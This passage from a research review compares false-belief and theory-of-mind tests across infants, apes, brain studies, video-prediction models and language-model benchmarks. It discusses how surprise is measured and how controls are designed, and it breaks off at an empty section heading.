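Helping tasks let the subject respond to a mistake without having to predict anything in time. In the best-known one, from 2009, an adult tugs at the empty box where he left his toy. The researchers gave this task to children of 16, 18 and 30 months (Buttelmann, 2017, *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*). Children who understand the adult's belief should fetch the toy only if he did not see it being moved.

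Most of the 18-month-olds behaved accordingly. The 16-month-olds fetched the toy for the mistaken adult but chose at random when the adult had seen it move. Other laboratories have reproduced the result only partly or not at all.

Beate Priewasser and colleagues proposed that children in this task work out what the adult wants without considering what he believes. They tested this by adding a third box that was always empty. The adult missed the toy's move, as before, but then tugged at the third box, where he had no reason to think his toy was. If children had been using his false belief to work out his goal, they should no longer have assumed he wanted the toy, but they still fetched it. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020), this suggests that the original task may measure an understanding of goals. The children may have seen only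 that the man wanted something and had missed what happened to his toy.

A second task is harder to explain this way. In 2010, Southgate and two colleagues had an adult put two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leave. Someone else swapped the objects. The adult came back, pointed to one box and asked for the "sefo" inside. If she had missed the swap, she must have meant the object now in the other box, and the 17-month-olds mostly chose that one. When she had seen the swap, they chose the object in the box she pointed to.

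Wenzel and colleagues repeated the task in Göttingen and Hamburg with 48 infants of the original age, twice as many as in any of the original experiments. Neither the infants nor older children showed any sign of taking the adult's belief into account, although many of the older children could pass a spoken test. Only the adult participants succeeded. The task may therefore be a poor measure of what children understand, so it can no longer count as good evidence for either theory. Both theories predict success, because the adult's belief and her registrations point to the same object.

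The result in great apes is clearer. Buttelmann and colleagues trained 34 apes to unlock boxes and then gave them the 2009 task. The apes received a grape whichever box they unlocked, so the reward did not favor either choice. They unlocked the box with the object in it on 76.5% of trials when the man had not seen the object moved and on 53.1% when he had (p = 0.015).

The second figure is a problem for the view that the apes understood his beliefs, because they should then have preferred the empty box. The researchers suggest that apes may find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. They also note that the 16-month-old infants showed the same pattern.

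A second experiment tested whether the apes were responding only to the man's ignorance. In the false-belief condition, he watched an assistant put the object in a box, said twice that it was in there and left. In the ignorance condition, he looked into the empty box, said twice that the box was made of wood and left while the assistant was still holding the object. In both conditions, the assistant then moved the object to the other box. The apes unlocked the box containing the object on 72.0% of trials when he was mistaken and 50.1% when he was ignorant (p = 0.027).

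This control goes further than most of the tests with infants, but it changed more than the man's belief. He had shown interest in the object in one condition and in the box in the other. An ape could have used this difference to guess what he wanted, as Priewasser's account would suggest. The two-systems theory also fits, because he had registered the object in the box only in the false-belief condition. Adding Priewasser's third box would better test whether the apes used his belief.

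### Do the two kinds of test use different parts of the brain?

If children have two systems, the two kinds of test might depend on different parts of the brain. In 2020, Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues compared brain structure with test scores in three- and four-year-olds. Success on spoken false-belief tasks was related to the structure of the temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus, which adults use to reason about beliefs. Correct anticipatory looks were related to the structure of the supramarginal gyrus instead. The team took this as evidence for two systems. Their earlier paper, *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind*, linked spoken success to the maturing of nerve fibres near the adult belief areas, independently of children's language, inhibition and anticipatory looks.

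The evidence from the spoken task is stronger than the evidence from anticipatory looks. Those looks were recorded during the film of the mouse in the tunnel, and Kaltefleiter and colleagues later found that children watching it mostly followed the mouse. A brain area related to the looks might therefore help children follow moving objects or predict actions rather than track beliefs.

Results from adults also make the separation between spontaneous belief tracking and explicit reasoning less clear. Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, found that the temporo-parietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex were active when adults tracked someone's belief without being asked to. Other researchers have found the same areas active when people reason explicitly about beliefs. Adults could have one system that serves both purposes, or two that share some areas.

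Autistic people may also show that the fast and slow systems can work separately. *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs* cites studies in which they did as well as others on spoken tests but not on gaze tests, as expected if they had learned to use the slow system without the fast one. But given the problems with anticipatory looking, the gaze results may instead reflect a difference in how they watch a film.

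### Five explanations compared

Three other explanations fit many of the same results: behaviour rules or submentalizing, the knowledge-first view that subjects represent what someone knows but not what they falsely believe, and Southgate's altercentric bias.

In the table, an explanation "predicts" a result that follows from its main claim. It "accommodates" a result that fits only if we add an assumption, such as that the test was too demanding. "Not covered" means the explanation is about other ages or species.

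| Result | Early competence | Two systems | Behaviour rules or submentalizing | Knowledge first | Altercentric bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds answer that Sally will look where the marble really is | Accommodates | Predicts | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| Children of two and a half pass an easier spoken test | Predicts | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Not covered |
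| Fifteen-month-olds look longer when a mistaken actor reaches for the toy's real location | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | Cannot explain | Cannot explain |
| In a similar test, infants of 17 to 20 months look equally long at both reaches | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts | Not covered |
| Toddlers look to the correct side in FB1 but the wrong side in FB2 | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Not covered |
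| Toddlers look at the mouse's exit more when the bear is ignorant | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Not covered |
| Eye movements follow a mistake about location but not one about identity | Accommodates | Predicts | Accommodates | Cannot explain | Not covered |
| Fourteen-month-olds search longer when a woman takes one toy for two | Predicts | Cannot explain | Accommodates | Cannot explain | Accommodates |
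| Toddlers fetch the toy more often for a mistaken adult than for a well-informed one | Predicts | Predicts | Accommodates | Predicts | Not covered |
| Infants of eight or nine months misremember where an object is if an agent missed its move | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Cannot explain | Predicts |
| Rhesus macaques have no expectation about a mistaken person | Not covered | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts | Not covered |
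| Apes look where a mistaken man should search | Not covered | Predicts | Predicts | Cannot explain | Not covered |

Some of these results are much more reliable than others. The failure of three-year-olds on the spoken test is beyond doubt, and other laboratories have reproduced the success on the easier version. Several teams have found that toddlers do worse in FB2 than in FB1. Powell's two attempts to replicate the 2005 looking-time result failed, and independent teams have yet to confirm the results with apes. Most of the results that the knowledge-first account can't explain are among the less certain ones, so that account looks better than a simple count would suggest.

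The explanation that toddlers represent what others know still has a serious problem. It implies that toddlers should have expected the bear in the ManyBabies 2 film to find the mouse more often when the bear had seen where the mouse went, but they looked at the mouse's exit less in that condition. No explanation predicted this result, and each can account for it only by assuming that something about the film hid what toddlers understand.

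Early competence and the two-systems theory often rely on the same kind of assumption to explain failures. Both can attribute failure in FB2 to memory and failure in a looking-time test to a confusing scene. These explanations are plausible, and Setoh's team tested a prediction based on one of them and confirmed it. In most other cases, researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results and haven't yet tested it.

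The five explanations also don't exclude one another. An eight-month-old might misremember where a ball is because someone else was watching it, while a two-year-old just follows the ball and a four-year-old reasons about beliefs. This mixture fits the present evidence better than any single explanation applied to every age and species. But it is harder to refute, so it needs tests in which the explanations lead to different predictions for the same subjects.

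### Experiments that would separate them

The simplest new experiment would be an FB2 version of Emma's story. Emma leaves her apple in the bowl, and while she is out, her brother moves it to the box and then takes it away. Children who understand her belief should point to the bowl. Children who instead point to the last container that held the apple should choose the box. If two-and-a-half-year-olds chose the bowl, Rubio-Fernández's objection would fail, though they might still be using the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

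Researchers could test infants with a third box, as Royka and colleagues did with monkeys. An actor would see a toy go into one box, miss its move to a second, and know that a third is empty. Infants who attribute a false belief to her should be surprised if she reaches into either the second or the third box. Infants who represent only her knowledge should have no clear expectation once she has missed the move, as seemed true of the monkeys. A condition in which she sees every move would show whether the infants can follow the scene.

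To test the two-systems theory, researchers would need to show the same children films in which someone is mistaken about an object's location and films in which someone is mistaken about its identity. The films would need to match in object, movements and length. The theory predicts that children will pass the location test and fail the identity test. The early-competence account predicts that this difference will shrink as the scenes become equally easy to follow. The main obstacle is that researchers would first have to find a location test that children reliably pass.

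Researchers could help to rule out behaviour rules by combining a blindfold with the granny-wolf puppet. Beforehand, half the children would try an opaque blindfold and half a similar-looking see-through one. In the film, the actress would wear the blindfold only while the puppet turned round, so she would last have seen the puppet in the same place whichever blindfold the child had tried. A rule about where she last saw it, or last had a clear line of sight to it, would give both groups the same expectation. If only the children who had tried the opaque blindfold expected her to go on looking for the wolf, they would have to be considering what she took the puppet to be.

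## Surprise and prediction as measures in artificial systems

Researchers have to infer what infants, apes and monkeys expect from their gaze. A computer model that predicts video outputs its expectation as numbers, which researchers can compare with what the film shows next. They have used this comparison to build machine versions of the violation-of-expectation method, mostly with films about solid objects and sometimes about agents' goals. One 2018 study also tested whether a network could predict the moves of an agent with a false belief.

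### How prediction error becomes surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model is built from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. One network, the encoder, converts a stretch of video into a list of numbers called a representation. During training, the researchers hid parts of ordinary videos, and a second network, the predictor, learned to predict the representation of the hidden part from the visible part. The training videos included none of the test films and had no labels marking events as possible or impossible.

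In the test, V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The encoder then processes the real frames. If the predicted numbers are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the numbers for the real frames are o₁, o₂ and so on, then:

surprise = |p₁ − o₁| + |p₂ − o₂| + … + |pₙ − oₙ|

The researchers repeat this along the film and average the results. They then compare two films that match except for one impossible event:

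difference = average surprise for the impossible film − average surprise for the possible film

A positive difference counts as a correct answer, so a model that guessed would be right half the time.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, which then drops. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a representation has only two numbers, and that the model predicts 0.8 and 0.3 for the moment after the screen drops. In the possible film, the ball is there and the encoder gives 0.7 and 0.4, so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. In the impossible film, the ball has vanished and the encoder gives 0.1 and 0.4, so the surprise is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If two earlier measurements were 0.2 in both films, the average surprise is 0.2 for the possible film and 0.4 for the impossible one. The answer counts as correct because the impossible film's average is higher, here by 0.2.

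### What V-JEPA got right

V-JEPA chose correctly for 98% of the pairs in a set of films called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. The team also tested 20 untrained networks with random settings, a control that infant researchers don't have. These networks have learned nothing about objects, so if they score above 50%, the films in a pair probably differ in some superficial way. In GRASP's films about whether a platform supports an object, the untrained networks averaged 58% and a version of V-JEPA averaged 98%, so a superficial difference can explain only a small part of that version's success there.

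V-JEPA did well when objects vanished, but no better than untrained networks on GRASP's videos about solidity and collisions. It also failed InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity, which depend on an earlier demonstration of the objects. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it could not have used the demonstration. This failure may therefore be due to memory, as with toddlers in FB2.

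Three other models scored only slightly above untrained networks. One predicted pixels instead of representations. The other two, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were language models that accept video, and developers have since replaced both with stronger ones. Because they produce only text, Garrido and colleagues asked them which film in each pair was impossible. Their test was therefore elicited, while V-JEPA's was spontaneous. This means the comparison doesn't show which system had learned more about objects.

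The team concludes that a system can learn to understand basic physics from video, without built-in knowledge of objects. This weakens the argument that such knowledge must be innate because it couldn't be learned, but it doesn't show how infants acquire theirs. Much smaller models may be enough for some tests. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report in *LeWorldModel* that a model with 15 million parameters reliably detects physically implausible events.

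All these films test only physical expectations, so a model could detect every vanishing ball without representing what anybody has seen. In a false-belief film, both endings are physically possible, and one is unexpected only because of what the actor saw earlier.

### Harder films and misplaced surprise

V-JEPA's success did not carry over to more realistic scenes. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, to find out whether it would learn more from a child's view of the world than from internet videos. They tested it on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with changing shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras. The model scored 50%, and a V-JEPA 2 model trained on over a million hours of video scored 52%. People score about 96%.

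A model that Garrido's team had trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored over 70% on every property in the original IntPhys, but only 54% on IntPhys 2. Its earlier success therefore depended heavily on the original's simpler films.

Su and colleagues suggest that models may need to learn from their own actions as well as from video. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't train a model on actions, and 472 hours of video is far less than a child sees. The surprise measure may also be part of the problem. When they plotted surprise frame by frame for two example pairs, the possible and impossible films in each pair produced nearly the same curve. When the curves are this close, whether the answer counts as correct depends on a tiny difference between their averages, which noise can easily produce.

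In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested whether a model's surprise occurs where the impossible event does. They marked the patches of each frame where the key object differed between the two films and calculated the difference in surprise for those patches alone. In one pair, the difference was 0.0691 in the marked patches but −0.0169 over the whole frame, so the usual whole-frame score counted a correct local response as an error. In another, the whole-frame difference was 0.0007 but the local one was −0.0318, so the model was scored as correct for surprise in the wrong place.

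For one model trained on children's head-camera videos, the whole-frame and local scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The whole-frame score was correct for 66 pairs and the local score for 71. Neither did better than guessing, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

The model that Su's team trained is a better example. In films that tested whether objects move along continuous paths, its score fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked patches. Most of its apparent success therefore came from elsewhere in the frame. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the encoder processes the frame as a whole and a missing object can change the numbers for other patches. But the original 80% is weak evidence that the model predicted the object's path.

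Some models also produced higher surprise scores for the possible film at the place where the violation occurred in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that the moving object in the possible film was harder to predict than the empty space in the impossible film. Infant researchers face a similar problem when one ending is simply more interesting to watch.

### Films about agents' goals

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to agents. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. In eight familiarisation trials, one shape, the agent, behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. The test of goals follows Woodward's two-toy experiment. The objects swap places, and in the unexpected ending the agent goes to the old place, which now holds the other object.

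The team trained three small networks on thousands of example episodes. Two scored about 48% on the test of goals and tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26%, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the old location. Twelve-month-olds also looked toward the old location in anticipation when Ganglmayer's team showed them the fish and the hand.

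These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and trained only for this benchmark. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that solved most of the tests almost perfectly. It has built-in assumptions that agents prefer certain objects and tend to take efficient routes to them. In the program, the probability that an agent in situation s makes move a is proportional to exp(β × Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is minus the remaining effort needed to reach the goal by that move, and β is the agent's efficiency. If one route takes 4 units of effort and another takes 6, an agent with β = 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to take the easier one, because exp(2) ≈ 7.4. An agent with β = 0 moves at random.

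The program estimates each agent's preference and efficiency from the familiarisation trials. Its surprise depends on how much the test film changes these estimates and on how improbable the agent's movements are. This measure is closer to surprise about an agent than picture-prediction error is. But for the reported scores, the program received the objects' positions directly instead of extracting them from video. Its success shows that its assumptions about preference and efficiency are enough to pass the tests, but does not show that a system can learn those assumptions by watching.

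Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer, a newer network design, on video. It matched infants' responses more closely than the 2021 networks did, although its errors still revealed problems.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar benchmark that uses three-dimensional animations and has particularly careful controls. In one test, an agent jumps while passing behind a screen. The screen then falls to reveal either a wall that explains the jump or empty space. A model could pass by treating every empty space as surprising, so in other versions the unexpected film reveals a wall with a doorway that the agent could have walked through. A network did fairly well on films like those in its training but struggled with new situations, which a program with built-in knowledge of planning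 and physics handled better. Shu and colleagues left out false belief because they consider it an ability that develops later than the ones they test.

### Do babies pass the baby benchmark?

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 58 infants aged 11 months films from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark over video calls. Between 47 and 49 infants took each of six tests. The table covers five of the tests and gives the models' scores on the full benchmark, where chance is 50%.

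| Unexpected ending | Did infants look longer at it? | Networks of 2021 | Bayesian program of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the object it has not been choosing | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| The agent takes its old detour after the obstacle has gone or moved | Yes | 93–99% | 94.9% |
| The familiar agent, not a new one, goes to a different object | No | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| The agent changes objects although its usual one is within reach | No | 74–82% | 99.7% |
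| The agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No | 67–80% | 98.5% |

A model can therefore score high on the benchmark without behaving like an infant. The benchmark's correct answers come from earlier infant experiments with other displays, and 11-month-olds tested on the benchmark gave only some of them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have been distracted by changes in the layout or may not have understood how the key worked. Even the infants' success with goals was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), although a smaller experiment by the same team had given the same result.

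In the sixth test, the agent had moved inefficiently from the start. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants still expected it to become efficient, but the infants did not look reliably longer when it kept taking detours (p = 0.119). They base this conclusion on the lack of a significant difference between this test and the one with an efficient agent, which is weak evidence that infants responded to both in the same way.

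To compare infants with machines, the team converted looking times and prediction errors to a common scale. The typical gap between the infants and a network ranged from 0.30 to 0.49 across the three networks. An imaginary model that was equally surprised by every ending had a gap of only 0.14. This shows that the networks matched the infants poorly and that most of the infants' preferences were weak.

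### Predicting the moves of a mistaken agent

Gandhi and colleagues point out that their benchmark tests goals, not perceptions or beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues had already tried to test false belief, using a machine counterpart of anticipatory looking. They trained a network called ToMnet to predict the next moves of other artificial agents.

The agents moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent preferred one object but had to step on a star before collecting it. The agents could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them, whereas ToMnet received the whole grid, an agent's path so far and four of that agent's earlier episodes. It then gave a probability for each possible next move.

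One time in ten, the four objects swapped places when the agent reached the star. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed, much as Sally goes back to her basket.

In the main test, the researchers forced an agent along a route that passed its preferred object on the way to the star. They varied the length of the route so that the agent either could or could not see the swap. They measured how much the swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back towards the object's old position. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the reduction would be (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

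The agents became much less likely to turn back when they could see the swap, but their behaviour did not change when the swap was out of their sight. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even for agents it had not encountered in training. Its predictions were less sharp for swaps in ordinary episodes. It correctly gave more weight to swaps near the agent but overestimated the effect of distant ones.

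Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that an understanding of false belief can arise from observing competent agents alone. ToMnet's predictions still matched agents' false beliefs when it had seen no swaps in training, so it had not memorised how agents behave after a swap. But it could still have learned that an agent's next move depends on what has been near its path, not on distant changes. This is a version of the behaviour rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

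The blindfold and barrier tests address this rule by drawing on the subject's own experience, but ToMnet learns about agents only by observing them. The researchers suggest that future systems might use their own experience to model others. In a machine version of the barrier test, researchers could train two networks to act in the grid, one with a barrier that blocks its view and one with a barrier it can see through, and then test what each predicts another agent will do behind the same barrier.

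The study also lacks an ignorance condition, since the tests used only agents that had already seen their preferred object. In a further experiment, the researchers trained agents to report their estimate of each object's location, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. Its predictions differed between swaps the agent could see and swaps it couldn't. But ToMnet needed the agents' reports as training data, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that an observer in the real world would rarely have direct access to what others believe.

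### Surprise without a proxy

Looking time and anticipatory gaze can give conflicting results for the same infant, but their counterparts in a neural network can both come from a single prediction. Suppose a network assigns an 80% probability to an agent going left and 10% to it going right. These probabilities correspond to anticipatory gaze. Once the agent has moved, researchers can calculate surprise, which corresponds to looking time, as −ln(probability). It is 0.22 if the agent went left and 2.30 if it went right. Boredom and distraction don't affect this measure, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times.

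Researchers who test artificial systems still have to decide how to summarise the predictions, just as infant researchers choose a look-away rule or a gaze score. Garrido and colleagues chose, for each physical property, the number of opening frames that gave the best score, although V-JEPA still did better than chance with one fixed setting. Gandhi and colleagues used the single most surprising moment in each film because averages gave lower scores. Both teams disclosed these choices, but choosing a setting by its score on the test makes that score higher than it would be on new films.

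A direct measure of surprise also doesn't reveal what caused it. A model may respond to a missing object, to the amount of movement or to a change elsewhere in the frame, and researchers need matched films to tell these apart. They can also retrain the system without a particular experience, a control that is impossible with children. Rabinowitz's team did this by leaving out the swaps.

The best film test of false belief would keep the ending the same and change only what the actor had seen earlier. Onishi and Baillargeon's TB-yellow and FB-green conditions come close. In both, the toy ends up in the yellow box, but the actor sees it move only in TB-yellow. If she then reaches into the yellow box, a model that takes account of her belief should have a higher surprise score in FB-green. Because the final reach would look the same in both films, neither its movement nor an empty space could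 explain the difference. The behaviour rule would still predict it, so researchers would also need a control like the barrier test.

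## False-belief tests for language models and embodied agents

ToMnet, the network that Rabinowitz's team built in 2018, predicted agents' moves without answering any questions about them. Researchers mostly test large language models the older way, with a written story and a question. This is an elicited test, closer to the Sally-Anne task than to the tests used with infants or apes. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of written tasks for small language models, lists Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time experiment among the experiments its tasks are based on. A written version can keep that experiment's plot but not its spontaneous measure, which was the point of the original.

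### Forty stories and a transparent bag

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Half were transfer stories like Sally's and half were contents stories, in which a container has a misleading label (*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*, 2024). GPT-4, the best of 11 models, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do (*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025).

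In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's early examples. In one contents story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that she thinks it holds chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original but often failed altered versions like this one. Ullman concluded that the models probably had no theory of mind.

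*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had turned just two of the 40 tasks into eight true-belief scenarios. This is a fair criticism of the test's size, but researchers need true-belief scenarios to find out whether a model simply expects every character to be wrong.

Newer models do well on the original stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can work through a problem in writing before they answer. All four got perfect scores on Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on harder stories about what one character thinks another character thinks. The team also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the models might have seen his during training. The models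 passed most of these, and Claude did better with its written reasoning switched on than with it off. But almost all of the models failed on two kinds of change to the transfer story.

### The same controls in written form

One of those changes shows how a new scenario can test for learned associations. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. When Adu comes back, he can see the flower as soon as he looks around the room, because it is *on* the suitcase, not inside it. All four models scored zero on stories of this kind. Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would go to the chest.

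This looks like a learned template. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. Both explanations could be true, since a model that can't easily represent the scene may be more likely to fall back on a familiar plot. Adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so it would help to know how many people get such stories right.

Ullman's transparent bag plays the same role in a written story as the see-through blindfold does in experiments with infants and apes. The infants and apes learned whether they could see through a material by trying it, whereas a language model has only the word "transparent". Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to the transparent-container story to find out where models went wrong. Often, the models did not infer that someone who sees a transparent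 container recognises what is in it. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. A model that fails for this reason is like a child who fails a control question about Sally's marble, and its answer is little evidence of whether it understands belief.

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to test whether models can track what a character sees, with 591 illustrated stories based on a picture-booklet test for children. In one kind of story, a child asks Grandpa for the big apple, but leaves hide the biggest apple from Grandpa, so he should pick the medium-sized one. A model passes a story only if it answers every question correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 98% of the belief stories that it could follow from the text alone, while people passed 84%. It did much worse on stories that combine beliefs about beliefs with desires, passing 57%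 without pictures and 29% with them. People passed only 25% of these, so the stories or the scoring may be at fault.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) pairs false-belief stories with matched true-belief versions. For example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the true-belief version, she watches Bob move it before she drives away. Asked where Alice would go for the truck, a model should answer Elm Avenue for the false-belief story and Juniper Lane for the true-belief version.

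Scores on a benchmark of reworded Sally-type stories show why models should be tested on both false-belief and true-belief versions. In results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. Both models are now old, but a newer model could also score perfectly on false-belief stories and still fail true-belief ones.

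Like the standard Sally test, the food truck story has only two possible answers, so it can't distinguish ignorance from false belief. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) includes both "uncertain" and a plausible but wrong belief among the answers. In one of its stories, Noor believes her cappuccino contains oat milk. If she tastes almond in the foam, she should change her mind. If she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, she should go on believing it is oat milk rather than become unsure.

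Models often treated a striking but weak clue, like the carton, as enough to change her mind. The best scores among 18 models were 86% for judging whether a belief should change and 75% for identifying the resulting belief. Three graduate students averaged about 94% on both tasks. The leading commercial systems of 2026 were not tested and might do better.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

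All these tests ask the model about a character. In the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call success on such questions literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to what others think and do. In simple games with very simple partners, they found a model could be good at either one and poor at the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

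Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, measured both abilities on the same tasks. Language models control agents, usually two or three at a time, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can send only a few messages and cannot enter every room. The agents succeed if all the objects end up where they should be. Afterwards, the researchers ask them questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The team kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had full information, so failure should not just mean that the agents couldn't find or carry things.

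In one task, a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only agent 0 knows this, and it isn't allowed to enter the kitchen, so it has to tell a teammate, but it does other jobs first. Agent 1 doesn't know which cabinet is right, guesses number 40 and sends agent 2 there with the frame. Agent 1 then announces that everything is done. Agent 0 mentions cabinet 43 only when the task is almost over. Agent 1's ignorance has turned into a false belief, which agent 0 could have prevented with one early message.

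The table covers the four models that completed all their runs and gives average scores for a single attempt.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Questions right, standard tasks | Hard tasks completed | Questions right, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

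Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task on all three attempts, although the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 45% refers to single attempts, on which the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. The gap is still large, but it doesn't appear in the standard tasks, where the four models in the table completed 28% of the tasks and answered 27% of the questions correctly, and both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering.

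The low completion rates on the hard tasks are probably due in part to how the team created them. An AI system wrote all the tasks, using earlier ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that leading models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. This difference doesn't explain why the models answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks, unless those questions happened to be easier.

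The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent didn't share a fact until a teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. Some of these agents may have been bad at planning rather than at tracking knowledge, since an agent could recognise that its partner doesn't know something and still send the message too late.

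Children's elicited and spontaneous responses also differ, sometimes in the opposite direction from models'. The youngest successful children in Clements and Perner's study looked towards the right place but named the wrong one, whereas models on the hard tasks did better at answering questions than at acting. Some older children are more like the models. In the Göttingen and Hamburg study, many could pass a spoken false-belief test but did not use an adult's belief to work out which object she wanted.

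The resemblance is loose because a child's glance at a window requires no plan and serves no assigned goal, while an agent in the simulated house has to find objects, coordinate with teammates and ration its messages. The closest counterpart to the agent's task in child research is a helping task rather than a gaze test. Helping tasks have a similar weakness, since a child may fail to help for reasons unrelated to belief.

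### Changing whose view a model reports

With language models, researchers can also look for the mechanism that produces an answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers varied the order of the sentences so that a model could not pass by repeating the last colour, and always mentioned two colours so that it could not pass by copying the only one.

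They then copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one text into another and checked whether the answer changed. They found two components with different jobs:

- One holds the colour. Replacing it changed the model's answer about Anna's belief, but the same component also changed its answer about the real cup almost as effectively. It is a general store for a value, not a special store for beliefs.
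- The other, which they call a router, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality. The researchers took it from a text in which someone believes something about a different object of a different colour, and put it into the neutral query "The cup is". The model would normally have answered red, the real colour. It now answered blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and never the colour from the other text.

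The router intervention worked every time in models from three families. A separate router for reality had the reverse effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

Like silencing part of a macaque's prefrontal cortex, these interventions provide causal evidence, but it is much more specific. They show that the models keep both colours available and select between them when asked. Behaviour alone also suggests this, since a model can answer both questions about the same text, but the interventions add an explanation of how the model keeps the two answers separate.

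The router experiments show less about how a model works out what someone believes, because their text states Anna's belief outright. In another experiment, the model had to infer the belief. Two characters painted a cup different colours, and an observer saw only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter she saw, the model's answer about her belief changed in 99% of cases. But a model would also pass by following the rule that people believe what they last saw. Steele and colleagues did not test whether models use a belief to predict what someone will do, and they take no position on whether models have or attribute beliefs in the philosophical sense.

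### Can a model pass by keeping track of events?

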